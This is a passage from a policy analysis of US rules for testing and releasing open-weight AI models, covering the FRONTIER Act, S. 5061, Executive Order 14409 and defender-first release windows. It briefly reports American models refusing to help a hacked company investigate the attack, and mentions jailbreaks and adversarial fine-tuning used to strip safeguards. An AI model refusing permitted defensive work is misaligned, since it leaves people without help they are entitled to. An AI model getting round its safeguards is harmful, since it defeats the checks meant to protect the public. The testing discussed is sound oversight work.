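The verifier also assesses the model less than the developer's safety framework, management and handling of the risks it has found. The developer has 14 days to answer a report's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the answer is adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but the developer doesn't have to delay releasing the weights until that assessment is finished. A developer could publish a model months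 before it gets the verifier's report.

The main safeguard against that is an emergency order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model immediately. The first order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. An order could stop the publication of weights only if someone found the danger before release. After publication, it would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, though it formally extends to derivatives too. Under the bill, the federal government could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through such orders, which would probably rule out informal arrangements like the one for GPT-5.6.

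Two of the bill's definitions would matter a great deal to an open-weight developer. One excludes risk from information that the public can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's open model gives the same ones. This is stricter than NTIA's approach to marginal risk. Elsewhere in the bill, though, help with weapons counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a rival's published model makes that help available. Under the other definition, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A testing company would then have to judge how much good a model will do, and skill in hacking or biology is little preparation for that.

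S. 2938 would tie release to testing much more directly. A developer would have to join an Energy Department programme and hand over whatever the department requests, including code, training data and weights. It could not deploy the model until it complied, and Legisletter notes that "deploy" includes an open-source release. The fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would include classified tests, blind tests and attempts to defeat safeguards with attacks at least as strong as real ones.

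As Legisletter summarises it, the bill sets no passing score and no deadline for the department to finish. If developers comply by handing over the materials and taking part, the bill is an intermediate mandate, because they can still decide to release a model after a bad result. But if the department can keep asking for more, it can keep release unlawful indefinitely, and the bill works as a licence. A fixed deadline would prevent this.

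OpenAI's blueprint best fits the definition of an intermediate mandate. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend fixes, but it could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

The blueprint says little about open weights, and some of its wording suits hosted models better. It calls for CAISI to judge a system's risk together with its safeguards, and for government purchasing it favors testing the system as deployed over testing the underlying model in isolation. For open weights, evaluators need to test the underlying model itself. Khan points out a similar gap in the blueprint's incident reporting, since a developer can't observe what happens to copies on other people's machines.

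Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail safety tests, Khan notes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a later, narrower draft bill that provides for registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again proposed independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The draft bill would still be an intermediate mandate, because developers could release a model unless the department obtained a court order.

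### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes a federal law more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. If President Trump, who has resisted binding rules, vetoed the bill, they would need many more Republican votes in both houses to reach the two-thirds required to override him.

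Neither bill had passed by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Legisletter lists no action on S. 2938 since it was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The FRONTIER Act has better prospects. It had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package.

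Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of how developers use AI to build more AI. That account includes no requirement tying the publication of weights to an outside test. OpenAI's blueprint has no bill of its own, but the company backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

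The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced another proposal on 19 November, while Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would rely on a government review window. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* finds no clear consensus on which ideas will survive, or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

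Outside auditing has the broadest support. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates favour it, and the voluntary accord Trump signed with AI companies in September includes outside auditors. A law requiring periodic audits of the biggest companies therefore looks much more likely than one requiring an independent test before each open-weight release.

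### Government testers

CAISI already does much of what a mandate would require, but only by agreement. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

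The British government's tester, UK AISI, also depends on developers' consent. In 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes could probably run an adversarial fine-tuning test if a developer gave them the weights. But they have mostly tested hosted models before release, and the White House said in August that its voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models.

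A government tester can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and doesn't depend on the developer for income. But it is also exposed to political pressure. Carvao warns that testing without legal limits, deadlines and a right of appeal could turn into licensing, and the customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 came a month after he wrote. Government testers may also favour the industry, because they have to recruit from a few AI companies and many recruits will expect to go back. Khan wants rules on recusal and a waiting period before testers can return to industry.

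### Private auditors and mixed systems

Several state proposals rely on private organisations instead. As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, with certified developers gaining a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, and would have let the public report misconduct.

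Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which uses private auditors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI. OpenAI's blueprint, which takes SB 315 as one of its models, describes the auditor's job as checking each year that a large developer follows its own safety framework. This check can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it won't reveal much about a new model if the framework doesn't require a hostile fine-tuning test.

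Khan questions whether private assessors are needed at all. They are useful when a government has too many assessments to do itself, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government testing could start sooner and stay more independent, although she accepts that a mixed system may make sense as the number of models grows. For open weights, one sensible division would be for CAISI to test for biological and cyber dangers, where testing requires classified knowledge, and for private testers to handle the rest under its supervision.

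### Payment, secrecy and legal protection

A private auditor has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. The FRONTIER Act forbids auditors who check compliance from having a financial stake in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result, but it leaves most of the rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department. Even if its pay doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Developers could also pay into a common fund, which the agency would use to pay the tester it assigns to each model.

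The bill does give verifiers one good reason to be strict. They can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Even strict reports may change little. According to Broadband Breakfast, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies may capture their testers and that the rules may protect large firms from competition. Her point about testers' limited influence applies especially to open weights, because a developer that ignores a bad report and publishes the weights can't recall them later.

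The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the public report but gives officials the full text on request. That is reasonable, but if a report explained exactly how testers made an open-weight model dangerous, anyone with the weights could do the same. The public version should give the results and the general method, and only the agency and the developer should get the details. Outsiders also need a way to contest excessive cuts. The bill lets federal officials and participating state attorneys general ask for a review, but it doesn't let researchers do so.

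Evaluators need some protection from lawsuits too, since a small testing firm could not pay the damages from a billion-dollar disaster. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is very generous, because a verifier that did careless work could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Making verifiers liable for serious negligence up to a fixed cap, backed by insurance, would give them more reason to be careful and still keep small firms in business.

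### How many testers would be enough?

Suppose that developers file 40 models a year and that each takes one team six weeks. That makes 240 team-weeks of work. If a team works 48 weeks a year, the tester needs

40 × 6 / 48 = 5 full-time teams

Five teams of eight specialists would need 40 people. If each person costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and computing, the total is $20 million a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest money need not be the main obstacle. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Khan thinks it will be harder to find experts whom AI companies would pay far more, and to set up computers for classified work, than to pay for the tests.

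Five teams would be enough only if filings arrived evenly through the year. If ten developers file in the same week, perhaps because a rival has just released an impressive model, the five teams finish the first five models on day 42 and the other five on day 84, well past a 45-day deadline. Meeting the deadline for all ten would take ten teams, which would stand idle for half of an average year. Retesting repaired models would add work.

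The main weakness Khan sees in OpenAI's blueprint is that the testing requirement works only if CAISI has the capacity to keep up. CAISI can't block a release, and if it misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead. A developer might even file in a busy month, when CAISI is more likely to miss the deadline. A late test may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can still fix what CAISI finds after launch. With open weights, CAISI can only warn people about what a late test finds.

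Barring a model's release until the tester has finished would remove that risk but could produce a backlog like the EPA's. Khan instead proposes a limited extension when the tester misses its deadline. With a single 45-day extension, the five teams in the example would finish all ten models by day 84, six days before the extended deadline. With 20 models, they would finish only half in time. An extension is therefore enough for a temporary surge in models but not for a permanent shortage of staff. When there is a shortage, the tester should start with the models most likely to exceed what open weights can already do, and allow the others to be released on the basis of the developer's own tests.

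## How do government review windows work, and do they reach open weights?

The United States set up a voluntary review window in the summer of 2026, but officials told AI companies that it would not cover open-weight models. A Senate bill would require a window of at least 21 days and makes no exception for open weights.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model reaches the threshold to be a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of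 a civilian body, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is over the threshold.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) emphasises that this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though many people took it to mean 30 days before public release.

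Suppose a developer plans to give its model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 15 March. The government could have access from 30 January, 30 days before the partners and 44 days before the public. The partner stage could also last much longer than two weeks, because the order sets no limit on it. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials three days would still be within the order's terms.

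The developer and the government choose the partners together, aiming to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no selection criteria. Just Security warns that a model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few favoured companies.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as ending a proposal for an "FDA for AI", but argues that the benchmark would give a later mandatory system much of what it needs. Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have required licences through this order, because it relies on no statute that would allow them. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use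 it to make officials keep to the 30 days.

The administration originally planned a 90-day window, and its length was one of the main points of dispute. Trump put off a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Just Security reports that cutting the window to 30 days was important in winning over sceptical companies.

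The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review window could miss a dangerous model: the developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the time may be too short to find the danger. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model as covered.

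### The exemption for open weights

An official said on 3 August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Constantin reported the same day in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it.

Officials met AI companies at the White House on 4 August and told them that the framework would not apply to Chinese open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. According to three Axios sources cited in Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), only closed models go through review, in secure environments, and the developer's own employees face limits on using the model for 30 days. These limits go further than the order,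 under which the government asks only for access.

The exemption does not come from the order either. The order defines a covered model by its cyber capability, regardless of how the developer plans to release it. Officials could therefore drop the exemption without a new order, and the public might not find out while the framework stays secret.

The administration's public remarks explain only part of the decision. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times. He also said that a regulatory regime would "strangle" the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. The first remark is a reason to spare American developers but not Chinese ones. The second is an argument against compulsory rules, but the framework is voluntary.

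Officials may also have had a practical reason in mind. A voluntary programme depends on developers' cooperation, and a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Ropes & Gray expects that even developers in other countries could face objections at home. If the framework covered only American open-weight models, it would delay their developers but not their Chinese competitors.

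Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company has a commercial interest in this because it sells access to closed models and competes with developers who give their weights away. But his position makes sense on safety grounds. The framework leaves out open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, even when they are as good at hacking as the closed models it reviews.

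The best defence of the exemption is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, so officials who test the closed models get some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But this warning depends on the lag continuing, and testing closed models doesn't reveal the faults of a particular open-weight model.

### Objections to the secrecy

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It also reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed the framework to companies. Many of the developers who benefit from the exemption therefore can't check what it covers.

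The effect of an exemption for open-weight models would depend on whether a model counts as open-weight before its weights are published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 were available on their developers' servers for some time before the weights came out. If a model counts as open-weight during that period, an American company could avoid review by promising to publish the weights later. If it doesn't, the exemption helps only developers who publish the weights on the first day, the riskiest way to release a capable model.

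Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, wrote to the administration on the day of the White House meeting. Their letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) asked nine sets of questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked what standards officials use to restrict a model, which laws they rely on, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese open-weight ones. As one example, they cited the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing to help.

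Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them. But the threshold and the procedure could be public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the framework with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published simple technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. Similar public limits for AI models would let developers work out whether to expect a review.

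The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Gizmodo reported that month that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set for internal controls, board committees and outside auditors. None of these deadlines concerns government access before release or the treatment of open weights.

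### The suspension of Fable 5 and the charge of licensing

According to the senators' letter, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order. The export-control order barred only foreign nationals from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours the company had to disable both models for everyone worldwide.

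The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators write that a later account described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's refusals. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a set group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that events like these have turned a voluntary framework into a licence. In his view, the steps did this together rather than singly, by giving the administration control over which models companies may release and when. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and he thinks every later release will face the threat of similar treatment. The Foundation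 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but he worries mainly about what a president could do with such a power in secret. Before an election, for example, officials could decide that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee was not. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

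Under the order as written, a developer may release its model if the government does nothing, so the review window is not a licence. The GPT-5.6 preview worked like a licence, however, because each customer needed approval. In the Fable 5 case, the department withdrew a model that Anthropic had already released, using a power that does not come from the order. A company that skips the voluntary review therefore breaks no rule, but it can't be sure that its model will stay available.

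I think "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June 2026, but two cases in one month are not enough to show a lasting system. The clearest evidence that the review is not licensing in practice would be a company that declined it, released a model as capable as Mythos 5, and faced no retaliation.

The exemption spares open-weight developers the review, but they still can't be sure the government won't intervene. Commerce could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic still controlled it. Officials alarmed by an open-weight model need to act before publication, and the framework gives them no set time to examine it, so they may be tempted to issue a sudden order just before release. A short window with clear rules could protect developers from such orders and also protect the public. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts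 a model, including open-weight models.

### Senator Warner's bill

Warner introduced a compulsory alternative, S. 5061, on 21 July 2026. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The provider would also have to enter the model in a public register before release.

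The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so. This wording suits open weights because it covers what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. The definition also includes biological dangers, which the order's benchmark leaves out. But with enough training, almost any capable model could be modified to do something dangerous, so which models the bill covers would depend largely on the tests. A new board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would develop them.

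The NSA could not block a release. It would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this arrangement a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence. The firm notes that the bill does not make release depend on finished tests and has no procedure for disputes over the results. If the NSA were still testing on day 21, the developer could release the model.

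Twenty-one guaranteed days may be more useful to testers than the order's "up to 30", especially since testers would also get the weights. For open-weight models, though, the bill's deadline causes difficulties because it depends on when the provider introduces the model into commerce, normally the hosted launch. If the bill had applied to Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to give the NSA access by 25 June, three weeks before its hosted launch and 32 days before it published the weights, which would have been reasonable. But the bill does not clearly require a second window when a company decides, months after a hosted launch, to publish the weights as well. It also does not specify how much further training makes a model a new one, so the NSA might have tested a weaker version of Mistral Large 4 than the one Mistral published.

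The penalties fit open weights even less well. A provider that violated the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by that person" was available without the NSA's guidance. If the provider handed over the model on release day and the guidance took 21 days, the minimum fine would be $2.1 million. An open-weight developer could argue that the fine stops accruing as soon as the weights are released, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

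Before enforcing the rule, the attorney general would have to give the provider seven days to correct the violation. Correcting it would require the provider to withdraw the model from commerce and give the NSA access. A company that hosts its model could launch too early, wait for the notice, take the model down and pay no fine. An open-weight developer can delete its own download page but can't retrieve the copies. Depending on how a court reads "withdrawn", the developer would either be unable to correct the violation or would avoid the fine even though deleting the page does nothing about the copies already downloaded.

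These problems are easy to fix in a redraft, and Warner will need to reintroduce the bill to pursue it after this Congress ends in January. It had no cosponsors at the end of August, according to PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass this session.

### What a window for open weights would need

The table compares the two existing designs with one that would suit open weights. The 30 days in the last column are illustrative.

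| | Order 14409 and the reported framework | S. 5061 | A window suited to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a secret cyber threshold | Models that are dangerous or could become so through modification | Models above a published threshold after hostile fine-tuning |
| Length | Up to 30 days | At least 21 days | At least 30 days from a complete filing |
| What the window comes before | Release to trusted partners | Introduction into commerce | Publication of the weights |
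| What the agency receives | Access in a secure environment | Weights and the software to run them | The final weights, with permission to fine-tune them |
| If the agency does nothing | The developer may proceed | The developer may proceed | The developer may proceed |
| If the agency finds a serious danger | No power to object under the order | Guidance that the developer may ignore | One extension, then a court order |
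| Penalty for skipping the window | None | At least $100,000 a day, avoidable by withdrawing the model | A single large fine, and a court order if there is still time |

The most important change is to tie the window to publication of the weights. A developer that already hosts the model could file while the hosted version is running, so the window need not lengthen a waiting period. As with a waiting period, substantial further training should restart the 30 days.

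The agency also needs a way to act on what it finds, because a developer can ignore guidance and publish dangerous weights anyway. As under the merger rules, it could extend the review window once by asking for specific information or repairs. After that, it would have to persuade a judge to block the release.

Handing weights to the government is less risky for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine how the government would protect their intellectual property. A closed developer could lose its most valuable asset in a leak. An open-weight developer already planned to publish its weights a few weeks later, so it would mainly lose the chance to fix problems before release. A leak would still deprive the public of the protection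 the review window provides, so the agency should keep as few copies as possible.

The NSA is a poor choice as the only agency to receive models for review. It knows a lot about cyberattacks, but biological risks are outside its main expertise, and foreign developers have good reasons not to give it an unreleased model. A law could let developers file with CAISI, which could call on the NSA for classified cyber tests. The law could also accept a report from a trusted foreign institute such as UK AISI. French or Canadian developers might agree to that, but Chinese developers might reject all of it. A review window that binds only American companies would delay the models that the government can already examine most easily.

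## When does early access for defenders give real protection?

Security teams with early access to a model could use a review window to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. A law could also add the same access to a waiting period or a staged release. The protection depends mainly on how long repairs take, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many take longer than the 21 or 30 days proposed for government review.

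### Two deadlines

In his comparison of release policies, Commey writes that selected defenders get the model on the first day but gain protection only when they finish deploying whatever it helped them build. They must finish before adversaries obtain a comparable model some other way and before the developer publishes the weights.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. A μ of 2.5 means that deployment takes 1/2.5 = 0.4 years on average, or nearly five months. Commey assumes that both rates stay constant. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is then μe^(−μt)dt, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Assuming the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results from the first day to the last:

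P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the developer never publishes the weights. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before publication.

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so adversaries need a little over a year on average. The first column of results uses those values, and the other two columns each change one of them.

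| Window | Commey's values | Defenders twice as fast (μ = 5) | Adversaries never find a substitute (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| 21 days | 13% | 24% | 13% |
| 30 days | 18% | 33% | 19% |
| 90 days | 42% | 65% | 46% |
| No end date | 72% | 84% | 100% |

In a 30-day window, stopping adversaries from finding any substitute would raise the chance of success by only about one percentage point, while doubling the speed of repairs would nearly double that chance. In about 75% of cases, neither side finishes before the window ends, and the developer then releases the model to everyone. A government that wants a short window to be effective should therefore spend its money on faster repairs.

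Adversaries' speed matters much more over longer periods. Commey gives the example of slow defenders, who take two years on average (μ = 0.5), facing fast adversaries, who take three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless window also succeeds only about 11% of the time.

The constant rates probably overstate the protection that the shortest windows give, because they allow some defenders to finish on the first day. If every repair took at least two weeks, an 11-day window would protect nobody. But the formula doesn't count a repair finished the day after publication, even though that repair would still stop later attacks. The formula also describes a single typical deployment, so a 42% chance doesn't mean that 42% of the world's computers would be safe. It leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders, which would shorten the window further.

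### Four release policies compared

Commey also compares four release policies to find which does the most good after including other benefits and harms: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release of weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. In his model, skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but the safeguards still deter some casual misuse.

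He ran the comparison with 2,048 sets of assumptions about thirteen inputs, including the two sides' speeds, the amount of casual misuse and how much it matters that the weights can't be recalled. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the sets, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

Commey chose a range for each input and spread the 2,048 sets evenly across those ranges, without evidence that the true values are equally likely to fall anywhere in them, so these shares are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, controlled access ranked first in 32.3% of the sets, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Its share fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

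The level of casual misuse strongly affects which option ranks first. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of the sets in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. As the extra protection produced by a wide community of defenders went from its lowest quarter to its highest, the share of sets in which safeguarded open weights ranked first rose from 26.8% to 60.4%. The general benefits of openness, such as privacy and local control, also affected the ranking at least as much as the adversaries' speed did. Commey varied the size of those benefits but never their order, so they favoured public release over control in every set unless he shrank them.

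The result for the defender-first window offers little support for a 30-day rule. For each set of values, the model uses whichever window length works best, up to two years. With Commey's basic values, the best window lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year limit he imposed. In 118 of the 642 sets where the window won, it also beat the next policy by less than 0.01 units, compared with a typical margin of 0.227 across all the sets.

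### Mythos and the shortage of repairs

The restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best real case to compare with the model. When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and did not release it to the public.

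Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders with early access had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble keeping up. They had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average may have left out many slow repairs because the project had only recently begun.

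Anthropic's public dashboard allows a rough check on Commey's μ. On 22 May it listed 1,596 reported open-source flaws and 97 patches, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The first 1,596 flaws had by then been with their maintainers for at least 164 days. If μ were 2.5, maintainers would have dealt with 67% of them, or about 1,080. Even if all 629 patches belonged to this oldest group, the share would be only 39%, which implies

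μ = −ln(1 − 629/1,596) / (164/365) ≈ 1.1

With that value and Commey's λ, a 30-day window succeeds about 8% of the time and a 90-day window 21%, roughly half the figures in the first column of the table. The estimate is crude. It may be too low, because Anthropic may not know of every patch, some reports were duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers reasonably leave minor flaws until later. It could also be too high, because it counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, whereas Commey's condition requires defenders to have deployed the patch.

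Critics have made the repair record look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. But the 217 come from a public ledger that reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the 37,966 to anyone. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained, more fairly, in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

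VulnCheck is more convincing on the burden these reports create. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them in bulk. Early access therefore shifts some of the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

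The large partners also have a backlog. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 135,000 flaws and more than 9,300 patches, based on data from 33 organisations and Anthropic's own scans. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws.

Most unpatched flaws may never cause harm. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. This supports repairing the most dangerous flaws first, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after an open-weight release, when many more attackers would have a model that could find and exploit the rest.

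### From a patch to a protected computer

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once Anthropic has reported it and the maintainers have published a fix. Companies and individuals still have to install the fix, and how long that takes varies widely. In October, a researcher showed that the secret keys behind eight of the Indian company eMudhra's security certificates were trivially easy to guess. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla within three, but expects other software that relies on them to take much longer.

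Linux fixes can take longer to reach users. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could let an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. The kernel's maintainers published a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many companies, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday. One researcher's scans found about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers, and he was already seeing traffic that looked like a search for the flaw. Two weeks of a 30-day window could therefore pass after the first patch before many users can install it.

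More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in its September update, about ten times the normal number, and over 1,400 in October. Administrators need to test such updates before installing them on systems that a hospital or factory can't operate without. They can set priorities, because the US government had listed only 26 Microsoft flaws as exploited this year.

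Commey would tie a defender-first release to results such as tested patches and protected systems, not only to a date. If those results were strictly required, the window might never end, since some users never update. A law could instead keep a fixed date and let the agency use its one extension only if it shows that particular serious flaws are still open and likely to be fixed with more time.

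### Gold Eagle

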